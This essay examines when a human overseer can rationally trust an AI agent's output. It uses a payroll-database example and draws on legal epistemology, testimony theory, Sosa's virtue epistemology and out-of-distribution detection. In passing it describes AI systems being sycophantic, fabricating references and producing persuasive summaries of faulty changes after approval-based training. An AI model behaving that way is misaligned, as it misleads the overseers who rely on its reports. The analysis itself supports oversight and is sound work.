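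Enoch and colleagues explain these reactions by whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone who relies on the odds would have believed that her ticket had lost even if it had won, but someone who checked the results in the newspaper would have seen her own numbers. If the bus had been red, the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses, but the witness would probably not have said "blue". Accepting the untested change because of the agent's record is insensitive too, since the record would look just as good if this change were faulty. A fault in the tested change would probably have shown up in the test.

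Probability theory has a measure for this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, an entry on the view that legal proof is a matter of probability, describes the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two rival hypotheses. For a proposed change, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the change is sound})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the change is faulty})}.$$

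A passed test has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.05, or 20, so it raises the odds that the weak agent's change is sound from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1. The strong agent's past record has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is the same whether or not this change is faulty. The record supplies starting odds of 99 to 1 but cannot help anyone pick out the faulty changes, and people can recognise this limitation even if they have no interest in the word "knowledge".

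Smith argues that sensitivity is nevertheless the wrong standard for a verdict. A witness with a secret grudge might have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw. Her testimony would be insensitive, but a court unaware of the grudge could still reasonably rely on it. Conversely, purely statistical evidence can be sensitive. Suppose Joe carries a television out of a shop during a riot, and 99 of the 100 televisions that left the shop that day were stolen. If Joe stole his on impulse and would otherwise have left without one, the evidence is sensitive to his guilt, but it still seems wrong to convict him on it. Smith adds that the court cannot tell whether this evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

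On that last point, the administrator is better off than the court. She can plant faults in copies of old changes and count how many her test catches. From this she can estimate how the test would respond to a fault, without knowing whether the present change contains one. The estimate is good only if the planted faults resemble the ones the agent makes.

### Could it easily have been wrong?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard prefers the idea of safety. A *safe belief* is a true belief that could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. How easily it could have been false depends on how much about the world would have to be different, not on how often such errors happen. The losing ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas the newspaper reader would have been wrong only if the paper's checks had failed.

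Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, extends the idea to risk in general by comparing two bombs. One explodes if certain numbers come up in the national lottery. The other explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, a poor football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Each bomb has a one in 14 million chance of exploding, but Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is much riskier because so little would have to change for it to explode.

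That is hard to accept as a guide to action. If the odds really are equal and the same people would die, a bomb squad that could defuse only one bomb would have no reason to choose the lottery bomb. People may have the intuition because they suspect that the absurd series of events is far less likely than stipulated. Pritchard answers that one could always construct another pair with equal odds, and that only someone who already equates risk with probability would call the bombs equally risky.

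Safety is more persuasive as advice about how to arrange things. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) recommends backups, such as a second safety system in a nuclear power station that starts if the main one fails. A test is a similar backup, because the tested change will do harm only if the agent slips and the test misses it, whereas one slip is enough for the untested change to do harm.

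In the same paper, Pritchard answers an objection by Ebert, Durbach and Smith. A homeowner wants to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the danger is actual, not just close, so he seems to need to know whether the asbestos is there before he can judge the risk. Pritchard replies that people can estimate how easily something could happen from the information they have, even if the estimate differs from the true risk. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the gap between his view and the one he rejects, because estimating how easily a change could be faulty, as an overseer with limited information would have to, is much like estimating a probability.

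### Would an error need explaining?

Smith's own proposal is that a verdict requires *normic support*, which can operate alongside a threshold of probability. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given the evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says that the bus was blue but it was red, something must explain the error, perhaps that she lied. If the only evidence is that most buses in town are blue, the bus being red needs no such explanation. A court can assess normic support from the evidence alone, which it cannot do with sensitivity.

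If the tested change turns out to be faulty, the administrator will want to know why her test didn't catch the fault. Perhaps the copy was out of date. If the untested change turns out to be faulty, she could simply count it among the 1% that fail. But software failures have causes, and engineers usually look for them. A company might well investigate every error by an agent this good. So it is unclear whether trusting the agent's proposal is more like believing that a lottery ticket will lose or like believing a witness.

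In another case Smith discusses, an American court held the Hertz rental company responsible for a truck because it was yellow and bore the Hertz logo, and 90% of such trucks belonged to Hertz. Smith argues that the logo gives normic support to the conclusion, and that attaching a percentage to a piece of evidence does not make it merely statistical. Testimony, for example, does not become merely statistical when someone measures the witness's accuracy.

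Two programs with the same high success rate can produce outputs of very different value. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time, but its verdict gives a patient no information. Another program examines each patient's scan and correctly classifies 99% of the ill patients and 99% of the healthy ones. Its overall success rate is the same, but its verdict depends on the scan, so it is much better evidence about that patient. An overseer can tell the two programs apart by checking how often each calls an ill patient healthy.

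The payroll agent may be more like the useless program than it appears. If it calls every change it proposes safe, that description is no evidence that this change is safe.

Normic support has its own critics. Smith accepts that it would rule out convictions based only on a *cold hit*, a match between DNA from a crime scene and a profile in a database, because an innocent person could match by chance. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA evidence fails the standard for this reason, so does virtually all other evidence used at trial. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support does not explain the reluctance to rely on bare statistics.

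### The case for asking only for a high probability

The opposing view is that a high enough probability is sufficient. Some of its best arguments come from Enoch and colleagues, even though they devised the sensitivity account. They ask readers whether they would rather have their children live under a legal system that convicts only on evidence meeting some philosophical standard, such as knowledge or sensitivity, or under one that meets no such standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the less accurate system "epistemological fetishism", and they repeat the charge as "knowledge-fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) also doubt that safety has much value for courts.

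They still think courts should be wary of bare statistics, because convicting on them weakens the incentive to obey the law. If a court would convict John whether or not he bought a ticket, the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. This argument is weaker for AI systems. If an agent's changes are accepted because of its record, its developer still has a reason to get each change right, since every error damages that record.

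Enoch and colleagues seem to be right about an overseer who only wants the payroll to be correct. If she knows that the untested change is more likely to be sound than the tested one, and nothing else is at stake, she should prefer the untested one. But that knowledge is easily lost. Suppose conditions change without anyone noticing, and both agents' fault rates rise by ten percentage points. The risk from the strong agent's untested change rises from 1% to 11%. The weak agent now gets 30 of every 100 changes wrong, but on average only 1.5 of those pass the test, along with the 70 sound ones, so the risk from a tested change is still only about 2%.

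Someone who bases trust on probability still has a good reason to want evidence about the individual output, because a check on that output protects the overseer even when the present case no longer resembles past ones, as long as the check itself still works.

### Is generative AI an unsafe source?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses safety to argue that nobody gains knowledge merely by trusting a system such as a chatbot. The argument has four steps:

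1. To trust a source is to rely on it, and relying on something is appropriate only if it could not easily fail.
2. A high success rate does not guarantee this. A parachute might open 99% of the time and yet come close to failing on every jump.
3. Generative AI sometimes fabricates facts and references in surprising ways, so its answers could easily be false even though they are usually accurate.
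4. It is therefore untrustworthy. And because knowledge requires safe belief, trusting it is not a route to knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Pritchard supports this step with the idea of "epistemic indifference", a term he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. On this view, generative AI usually produces accurate answers because its training leads it to imitate experts, but it has no concern for truth. As evidence, Pritchard points out that a chatbot usually withdraws a false answer as soon as a user challenges it, which suggests that it was neither honestly confused nor trying to deceive. He adds that altering an image in ways people can't notice can make a system describe it completely wrongly.

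This evidence is not strong enough to support the conclusion. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, mentions that language models are also sycophantic. A tendency to agree with users would produce the same quick retractions however the model reached its original answer. The work Pritchard cites on altered images dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

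Pritchard's argument still applies if errors become very rare, because a lottery ticket could easily win however long the odds. By the same reasoning, an error rate can neither refute his argument nor support it. If 1% of parachutes fail, the cause may be a design that nearly fails on every jump, or it may be one bad batch, in which case the other 99% are perfectly safe. An AI system's remaining errors could likewise be concentrated in a few kinds of request, such as questions about obscure publications, and its answers to other questions might be ones that could not easily have been wrong. In that case, safety varies from answer to answer, and his verdict on generative AI as a whole is too broad.

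Pritchard could reply that a skydiver who can't identify the bad batch should distrust every parachute. That reply is good when a user has no idea where a system's errors occur, but weaker when an overseer knows that her agent fails mostly at one kind of task and can see that this task is of another kind.

The argument also doesn't apply to outputs that have been checked. Pritchard says that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. The administrator who has tested the change could therefore know that it is sound, even if Pritchard is right about the agent. But the support must be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras that point at the same spot from a similar angle. If one records a passer-by who merely looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so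 the second recording adds little. Having a second copy of the agent review the first one's work may add just as little.

### Taking an AI system's word for it

A user who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it is doing something like taking a person's word. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to do that. Tyler Burge argued in the 1990s that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally present things as true because they are true.

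Elizabeth Fricker thought this licensed gullibility. She held that a listener needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent about this subject on this occasion, though the grounds can be as modest as having watched for signs of confusion or dishonesty. Her position is a form of *reductionism*, the view that testimony justifies a belief only if the listener has other evidence that the testimony is reliable.

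Neither account obviously applies to AI. Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Bell presumes that present systems have no intentions. Bell's solution is to reason about them as if they were human witnesses, while keeping track of where the comparison fails.

Intelligibility is a poor reason to presume that a source is reliable, so Burge's default fails quite badly here. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2023), Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues asked two chatbots for a short essay with references on a topic in the philosophy of mind. Each chatbot included a plausible reference to a publication that did not exist. Newer systems may do this less, but the example still shows that a process that doesn't track the facts can produce intelligible, well-formed text.

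AI systems also lack the accountability that supports trust among scientists. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) explains that scientists accept results they cannot check because the colleagues who produced them can be held to account, and because reviewers and institutions look for carelessness and fraud. Scientists also rely on instruments they don't understand, provided that someone who does understand them takes responsibility. An AI system cannot take responsibility itself, and Koskinen argues that for many such systems, no human fully understands how they reach their results.

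Fricker's sincerity requirement does not apply if the system has no intentions, but the overseer can still ask for grounds to think the system competent about this subject on this occasion. The system need not hold beliefs to be useful. Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. He thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it, but agrees that they can and should rely on what she teaches.

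Heersmink and colleagues suggest that the search for grounds for trust start with Alvin Goldman's list for laypeople judging experts. It covers the quality of the expert's arguments, agreement with other experts, standing among them, track record, and interests or biases. A polished argument from an AI system is weaker evidence than one from a person, because the system can produce one for a false conclusion too. The track record is stronger evidence, since companies can test a system thousands of times, but it mainly shows general competence. Agreement from independent experts is the cue on Goldman's list that bears most directly on a single answer.

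### Reasons to think again

Burge and Fricker agree that further information can take a justification away. Philosophers call such information a *defeater*, and John Pollock distinguished two kinds.

A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the administrator discovers that the pay-run program still looks for bank details in the old table, she has a reason to think the change will stop people being paid.

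An *undercutting defeater* removes the evidence's support for a conclusion without suggesting that the conclusion is false. Suppose the administrator is inclined to accept a change because it passed her test, and then learns that the copy she used contained no bank details. The change may still be fine, but passing the test is no longer evidence that it is.

The distinction affects how far she should revise her view. With the weak agent, a passed test had raised the odds that the change was sound from 4:1 to 80:1. Learning that the test was worthless brings the odds back to 4:1, a 20% risk of a fault. The discovery about the pay-run program would push them far below 4:1, however good the agent's record.

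### Should the overseer's own judgement count?

An overseer's own opinion may also conflict with the AI system's. Linda Zagzebski and others defend *preemptionism*, the view that a person should let an expert's judgement replace her own reasons instead of adding to them. The main argument for it, due to Zagzebski and Joseph Raz, is that someone who mixes her own judgement with that of a more reliable source will tend to be right less often than if she had followed the source alone. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) formulates a version of preemptionism for AI systems and argues against it.

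Suppose the company adds an AI reviewer that labels each proposed change sound or faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer labels 950 correctly, and the administrator, judging on her own, labels 900 correctly. They disagree on 110 changes, of which the reviewer is right on 80 and the administrator on 30. If she gives both opinions equal weight by siding with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to correct 15 of the reviewer's mistakes and add 40 of her own. Her expected accuracy is then 92.5%, compared with 95% if she always follows the reviewer.

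Lange's main reply is that no authority is infallible or knows everything a user knows. Suppose that in 20 of the disagreements, the administrator has information the reviewer lacked (for example, another team phoned to say it will rename a table that evening), and that she is right in 18 of them. If she overrides the reviewer only in those 20, she corrects 18 mistakes and adds two.

| Policy | Expected correct decisions out of 1,000 |
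|---|---|
| Follow her own judgement | 900 |
| Side with herself in a random half of disagreements | 925 |
| Always follow the AI reviewer | 950 |
| Override only with information the reviewer lacked | 966 |

So the preemptionists are right that careless weighing lowers accuracy, but wrong if they think all weighing does. Lange also objects that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it, and that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

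Lange proposes a *total evidence view*, on which an AI output is one of the user's reasons, though often a strong one. In practice, the user defers to a system with an established advantage unless the question is outside the domain where the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

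Despite its name, this rule involves little weighing, because the user defers outside the four conditions. A preemptionist could accept the conditions about domain and recurring errors, which concern whether the system is an authority on the question. The dispute is about the user's independent reasons. The administrator's confidence is not enough to justify an override, since she was presumably also confident in many of the 80 disagreements in which she was wrong. Overriding the reviewer raises her accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. The company can check this by recording each override, her reason for it and how the change turned out.

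## Was the system, and the overseer, competent under the conditions of the moment?

A record of the administrator's overrides would show how often she is right when she disagrees with the AI reviewer. Like the agent's trial, it gives an average, and she may do much worse than that on a particular evening. She may have been at work since six in the morning, or the change may affect a part of the database she hasn't touched for years. The agent may also do worse than its average, for example because someone gave it last year's description of the tables.

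Ernest Sosa's theory of competence separates lasting skill from such passing conditions. Sosa pioneered *virtue epistemology*, which judges a belief by the abilities or character of the person who holds it.

### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa's standard example is a driver. A good driver's skill resides in her brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it even when she is asleep or drunk. Sosa calls this skill the *seat* of her competence. To drive well she must also be in the right *shape*, meaning awake, sober and alert, and in the right *situation*, such as on a dry, well-lit road. A driver with all three has the *complete competence* to drive well here and now. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) gives the example of a good driver caught in a hurricane, who still has the skill but lacks the complete competence.

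Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, compares two prosecutors. Someone has drugged both of them, taken their documents and locked them in the courthouse basement, so neither could win a case today. One would do well if she were sober and in court with her papers, while the other would not know how to proceed even then. An overseer whose agent has failed needs to know whether it lacked the skill or the right conditions, because a new session with the right files can help only an agent that has the skill.

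Sosa writes about drivers, archers and athletes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) finds his theory particularly useful for artificial agents and for teams of people and machines. But *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* (2023) warns that virtue epistemology can't be applied to AI unchanged, because people and AI models have different cognitive resources. The last two columns of this table extend Sosa's theory beyond what he wrote.

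| | Driver | Coding agent | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (seat) | Ability to drive, even while asleep | Model weights, the numbers fixed by training | Knowledge of databases and how changes to them fail |
| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | State of this run, such as the files it has read and whether its tools work | Rested, with time to look |
| Situation | Dry, lit road | The request, the database and the programs that depend on it | An up-to-date copy for testing, and a change she understands |

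The boundaries are less clear for an agent than for a driver. An outdated file belongs to the agent's situation until the agent reads it, and then to its shape. The choice of label matters less than two other differences. First, the agent's shape can change completely from one run to the next, but the administrator may have a log of which files it opened and which commands failed, and so can often learn more about its shape than a passenger can about a driver's. Second, a provider may replace the model behind a product, and then even the agent's skill is no longer what the company tested.

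To test for a skill, Sosa asks whether someone would succeed reliably enough if she tried while in proper shape and properly situated. A benchmark tests nearly the same thing. System-level certification mostly tests the weights, and it assumes that the system's shape and situation will be as good in use as they were in the test. The company's trial began each task in a fresh session with working tools, so the result shows what the agent can do under those conditions, but not whether they hold this Thursday.

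Suppose, though, that the testers mistakenly gave the agent an outdated description of the tables in 20 of the 100 structural tasks. It got 16 of those 20 wrong, but only 5 of the other 80. The 21% error rate for structural changes therefore combines a 6% rate with the current description and an 80% rate with the outdated one, although the agent's weights were the same throughout. If the log shows that the agent read the current description this afternoon, the administrator can start from 6%. If it read the outdated one, she should expect a fault, even if the agent has a good certificate.

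### Success through competence

Sosa judges every kind of attempt, including an attempt to answer a question correctly, by the same three standards. An attempt is *accurate* if it succeeds, *adroit* if it shows competence, and *apt* if it succeeds because of competence. In his review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, Greco repeats Sosa's example of an archer who shoots skilfully but hits the target only because one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

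A database change can succeed in the same way. Suppose the agent works carefully from an outdated description and refers to a table by its old name. That evening another team happens to restore that name, and everyone gets paid. The agent's competence didn't cause the success, so the success is no reason to expect the next change to work.

An attempt is apt only if it succeeds, and the administrator must decide before she knows whether the change will work. At that point, she can establish at most that the agent worked competently and that conditions were right. Warranted trust can still turn out badly, so it is closer to an adroit attempt than to an apt one.

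Sosa also asks whether someone chose well when to make an attempt. He told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that an archer in a competition has almost no choice of shots, but a hunter can choose. His huntress, Diana, might be drunk and shooting in the dark, yet hit a distant animal through sheer dexterity. The shot would be apt but badly chosen. A shot is *fully apt* if it is apt and the archer was guided in taking it by her competent judgement that it would be apt.

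An overseer is more like the hunter, because she can hold a change back. Sosa regards holding back as a performance that can be good or bad, since the aim is to make an attempt if and only if it would be apt. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, and an overseer who rejected every change would never approve a faulty one, but neither would show much competence. If the administrator had accepted all 100 structural changes in the trial, she would have let through 21 faulty ones. If she had held back the 20 that rested on an outdated description, she would have let through only 5 faulty ones, but she would also have delayed 4 sound ones.

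### Trust as a performance

Carter applies this theory to trust. On his account, to trust someone is to hope that they will take care of something as entrusted, while running some risk that they won't. The trust succeeds if they do. People can be bad at trusting because they are naive or cynical, or because they misjudge what they stand to lose or what the other person would gain from a betrayal.

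*Trust competence* is a disposition to trust successfully often enough when in proper shape and properly situated. How often is enough depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely 30% of the time may be competent, but a cyclist who falls off on half of her rides isn't. To be in proper shape, a person must be mentally fit and must not have been tricked or coerced into trusting. She is properly situated if the risk she runs, and the skill and effort the other person needs for the task, are within normal limits.

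Carter uses three cases to show what can be missing. In the first, Inspector Pazzi relies on a museum curator, Dr Fell, to help him catch an art thief. Pazzi knows that Fell has always been trustworthy, but the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin and so decides not to betray Pazzi. Pazzi's trust was competent and successful, but it was not apt, because it succeeded through the coin flip rather than his judgement. Something similar can happen with AI agents, since many choose their output partly at random. The same request may lead to a sound change on one run and a faulty one on the next. If so, an administrator who relied on the agent's good record and got the sound change was as lucky as Pazzi.

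Mr X overestimates his influence over people. He trusts Mrs Y with a secret, and she keeps it. The risk was normal, so his trust was apt. But he would just as readily have told her something she could have sold for a fortune, because he doesn't know the limits of his competence. An administrator is in the same position if she rightly approves a payroll change she understands but would have approved a firewall change she didn't understand just as confidently.

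Carter calls the better kind of trust *convictive*. It is fully apt trust, in which a competent assessment of the risk guides the decision to trust. The last case, about Sherlock, shows why this guidance matters. He correctly judges that entrusting an important task to Mrs Hudson is a safe bet, but he is bored, so he flips a coin and entrusts it to her because of how the coin lands. His assessment is sound but does not influence his decision. Similarly, if an administrator studies the agent's log and finds nothing wrong, but would have approved the change anyway because payday is tomorrow, her review could not have stopped a bad change.

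Carter writes about trust between people, which involves goodwill and a risk of betrayal. Extending his account to an AI output requires dropping both and counting the trust as successful if the output is correct and fit to act on.

Carter's conditions also need changing. He does not count it against a person's competence if she trusts badly when someone has manipulated her, because he regards manipulation as abnormal. But companies often train AI models partly on people's approval, which can reward text that sounds convincing whether or not it is right. Persuasive summaries of faulty changes are therefore a normal part of an overseer's work, and she needs the skill to resist them. She also cannot count on the risk being normal. An agent can propose a change affecting every employee as easily as one affecting a single employee, so the company has to limit what one person may approve alone.

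Carter also answers the worry that monitoring drives out trust by arguing that convictive trust mainly requires people to examine their own competence and the conditions for using it, which doesn't threaten the trust. The administrator can inspect the agent as much as she likes, but Carter is right that she should also examine herself. Suppose her test normally misses one faulty change in twenty, but late at night she skips some comparisons and misses one in four. If 21% of changes are faulty, the risk that a change she passes is faulty rises from 1.3% to 6.2%.

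### What an overseer may take for granted

Nobody can check everything on which a decision depends. Sosa observes that an athlete must consider how tired she is and how far away the target is, but is not negligent if she ignores the possibility of an earthquake. He calls the things she may ignore *background conditions*. Carter lists five features of such a condition:

- It must hold if the person's skill, shape and situation are to be in place.
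- It has nothing to do with the activity as such.
- It need not hold safely, so it could easily have failed.
- The person need not know that it holds.
- The performance is no worse if the condition could easily have failed.

His example is a lender who trusts a borrower to repay a debt online. If the lender trusts well in other respects, he may simply assume that the banking system is working, that hackers haven't stolen his identity, and that nobody has slipped him a drug that impairs his judgement. He may assume this even if one of these problems nearly occurred.

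By this standard, the administrator may assume that the processor adds correctly and that the power will stay on. She may not assume that the agent read the current description of the tables or that her test copy is up to date, because these are part of the agent's situation and her own. The difficult cases fall between these. For example, the date on her copy is right only if the backup server's clock is right. Clocks have little to do with judging database changes, so Carter's list suggests that she can ignore this one.

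That is reasonable until there is a sign of trouble. In a passage Greco quotes, Sosa says such assumptions hold "absent indication to the contrary". If the clock has been wrong twice this month, the administrator should check it. But she may need to go further than the theory requires, because Sosa and Carter are asking how much credit a performer deserves. A fielder deserves full credit for a catch even if the stadium lights nearly went out. The administrator's credit doesn't matter to employees waiting for their pay. If a condition could easily fail and she can check it in ten seconds, she should do so, whether or not the theory lets her assume it holds.

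Failures that leave no sign are harder to deal with. Sosa imagines Simone, a fighter pilot whom the air force regularly tests in a simulator so realistic that she always believes she is flying. According to Greco, Sosa now holds that on a day when Simone really is flying, she knows it, and even has the higher grade of knowledge corresponding to full aptness, but lacks *secure knowledge* because she could so easily have been in the simulator. The administrator would be in a similar position if her copying tool sometimes supplied last month's data without warning but happened to work today. She can do little about a fault she cannot notice, but the company could, for instance, make the tool display the date of the newest record in each copy.

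### Confidence that keeps up with the system

In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) also considers the moment of decision, but focuses on the system rather than the person's competence. He argues that a system's trustworthiness changes after deployment because customers, markets and medical practice change. Developers estimate trustworthiness before release through extensive testing. A physician about to act on a prediction can't rerun those tests, and so has to form an impression from the image, the system's explanation, similar cases, certificates and other users' assessments.

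Ferrario treats this impression as a *credence*, a belief held with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let $c(t)$ be the user's confidence at time $t$ that the system is trustworthy, and $r(t)$ the objective probability that it is. To interpret this probability, he imagines many copies of a system working in different places, each of which either does or does not meet a standard set by the designers. The user's confidence is accurate enough if

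$$|c(t) - r(t)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. It is *justified* if it results from an assessment process that tends to produce a high proportion of such accurate credences.

Suppose the administrator stays 95% confident all year that the agent meets the company's standard, because last winter's tests gave that figure. The true probability is 95% until the company reorganises its databases in June, and 60% from then on. With a tolerance of ten points, her confidence is accurate until June and far too high afterwards. On Ferrario's account, it is not justified even in March, when it is exactly right, because repeating an old test result is a poor way to track a changing system.

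This is closer than a certificate to what an overseer needs, but it still concerns the system at a given time and not one of its outputs. One could replace "the system is trustworthy" with "this change is sound" and ask whether the administrator's way of judging changes yields accurate confidence. She would then face the generality problem herself, since her way of judging changes may work well on quiet mornings and badly the day before payday. Also, nobody can observe $r(t)$ directly. Ferrario says it is mainly of theoretical use and suggests that researchers estimate it from a system's history of retraining and malfunctions. He also proposes experiments with stable, slowly degrading and quickly degrading systems to see whether users' confidence follows the changes.

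### Care, humility and vigilance

Another branch of virtue epistemology emphasises intellectual character over skills such as good eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives the example of criticising a belief because it results from hastiness. The colleague who approved a change without reading it because he wanted to go home had the skill to judge it, and may have been in good enough shape, but didn't use that skill.

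Care leads the administrator to open the log even though the agent's summary looks fine. Humility, which Mr X lacks, leads her to pass the firewall change to a network specialist. Vigilance keeps her alert to signs that something she takes for granted has failed. These traits help explain why only some overseers make the assessment that Sosa and Carter ask for. They can't replace skill, since a conscientious person who knows nothing about databases will read every line of a change and still miss the fault.

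Some researchers want the AI system to have the virtues as well. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that trustworthy agents must show competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors". An agent like this would be easier to oversee, but the administrator would still have to find out whether it behaved this way in this run.

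### Does judging one's own competence help?

On Sosa's account, the administrator must competently assess whether she is competent to judge a change, but she doesn't have to assess that assessment too, so there is no endless regress. Carter and McKenna explain in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge* that the understanding he asks for is itself only *animal knowledge*, his term for a true belief that a person holds through competence. A driver who decides that she is too tired to drive has to be good at noticing tiredness, but she doesn't have to verify that she is good at it. If she is bad at it, she may never find out. A company can guard against this problem in its overseers by recording which changes they felt able to judge and how those changes turned out.

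The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objects that this kind of reflection does not make beliefs more reliable. He also denies that Sosa's *reflective knowledge*, which adds a perspective on one's own competence, is a distinct kind of knowledge. He compares it to "consultative knowledge", which someone might define as knowledge a person has after asking their friends. His evidence is that people are bad at telling by introspection what caused their beliefs, such as whether an irrelevant starting figure influenced an estimate.

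Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion. He says that he isn't a mechanic but can notice that his car is running oddly and take it to one. Likewise, people who realise that much of what John tells them is false can stop believing him without knowing anything about their own mental processes. The administrator's use of the log is this kind of reflection. In the invented trial, using the log would have kept out 16 of the 21 faulty changes.

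Kornblith is still right that an expert who reads a four-line change and sees that it is correct can know this without thinking about her own competence. Carter agrees that apt trust requires little or no such reflection. Kornblith is also right about introspection, since the evidence suggests that an overseer shouldn't rely on feeling alert. Her hours worked and the number of planted faults she has caught this week are probably better guides. Perrine adds that knowledge often has to spread through a community, which may not accept a new instrument such as the telescope until someone can explain why its results deserve belief. An overseer who has to justify her approval to an auditor must be able to give the same kind of explanation.

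### Who decides which conditions are proper?

A more serious objection is that the phrase "proper shape and situation" hides the reference class problem. There are endless combinations of skill, shape and situation, and somebody has to decide which count as competences. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports Sosa's answer that the right conditions are partly those in which a society values good performance. People judge eyesight in good light because that is where they need it. Gómez Alonso agrees that practical interests determine which conditions people select.

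An agent's developer also has interests, and could reduce the agent's reported error rate on structural changes from 21% to 6% by saying that an outdated description is not a proper condition. It could then find something unusual about each of the five remaining failures and exclude those as well. The agent would then have a perfect record with no predictive value. James Beebe's theory of reliability led to the same result.

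The defence is to have the people who need the work done choose the conditions before they see the results. If a fifth of a company's table descriptions are out of date, an agent that can't cope with them isn't competent for that company, however well it does elsewhere. Choosing conditions this way doesn't solve the reference class problem, since few past cases may match the conditions the administrator finds. But she can use Sosa's three parts to look for things that could affect how the agent works, such as the files it has read.

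They also let her divide the work with people who know the agent well. Those people can find out in advance which conditions affect the agent, so the overseer only has to check whether those conditions hold now. The company learned what outdated descriptions do only because its testers supplied them by mistake. If the testers had supplied the right description every time, the agent might have made about six errors in 100 structural changes, and the record would not have shown the effect of an outdated description.

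## How can an overseer tell that present conditions differ from the tested ones?

The administrator knows to check which table description the agent read, because an outdated one spoiled 16 of the agent's trial tasks. But she learned nothing from the trial about conditions it didn't include, such as the new version of the database software that another team installed last week. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. To allow for such a shift, she needs some sign that the current case differs from the tested ones.

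### Three kinds of shift

Present conditions can differ from the tested ones in how often each kind of input arrives, how often each answer is right, or which answer is right for a given input.

| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | After a merger, half of the agent's requests are structural instead of a tenth, but each request still calls for the same change |
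| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | In winter more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Often $P(X)$ | Another team rewrites the pay-run program, so a request to move bank details now calls for a different change |

With the mix of tasks after the merger, the agent's error rate would be 11%, as calculated earlier.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that in an epidemic more people have the disease, while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms. They think it is more useful to separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and harm is hard to judge by eye. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images distorted in several ways. The only distortion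 that consistently hurt its accuracy was moving the digits to one side, which arguably looks the mildest to a person.

### Scoring a single input

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors for classifiers use one of three scores.

A distance score uses the *features* of an input, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that a neural network computes just before it chooses an answer. The detector finds the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$ and measures how far the new input lies from the nearest average:

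$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features normally vary, so a given gap counts for more in a direction where training examples differ little. A density score estimates how common inputs like $x$ were in the training data. A model-based score is usually the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and the detector flags inputs for which that probability is low.

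Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that all three can fail for reasons that better engineering won't remove. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The distance score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Model-based scores treat uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. But a classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary photograph because it shows two known objects, and confident about an unfamiliar striped texture.

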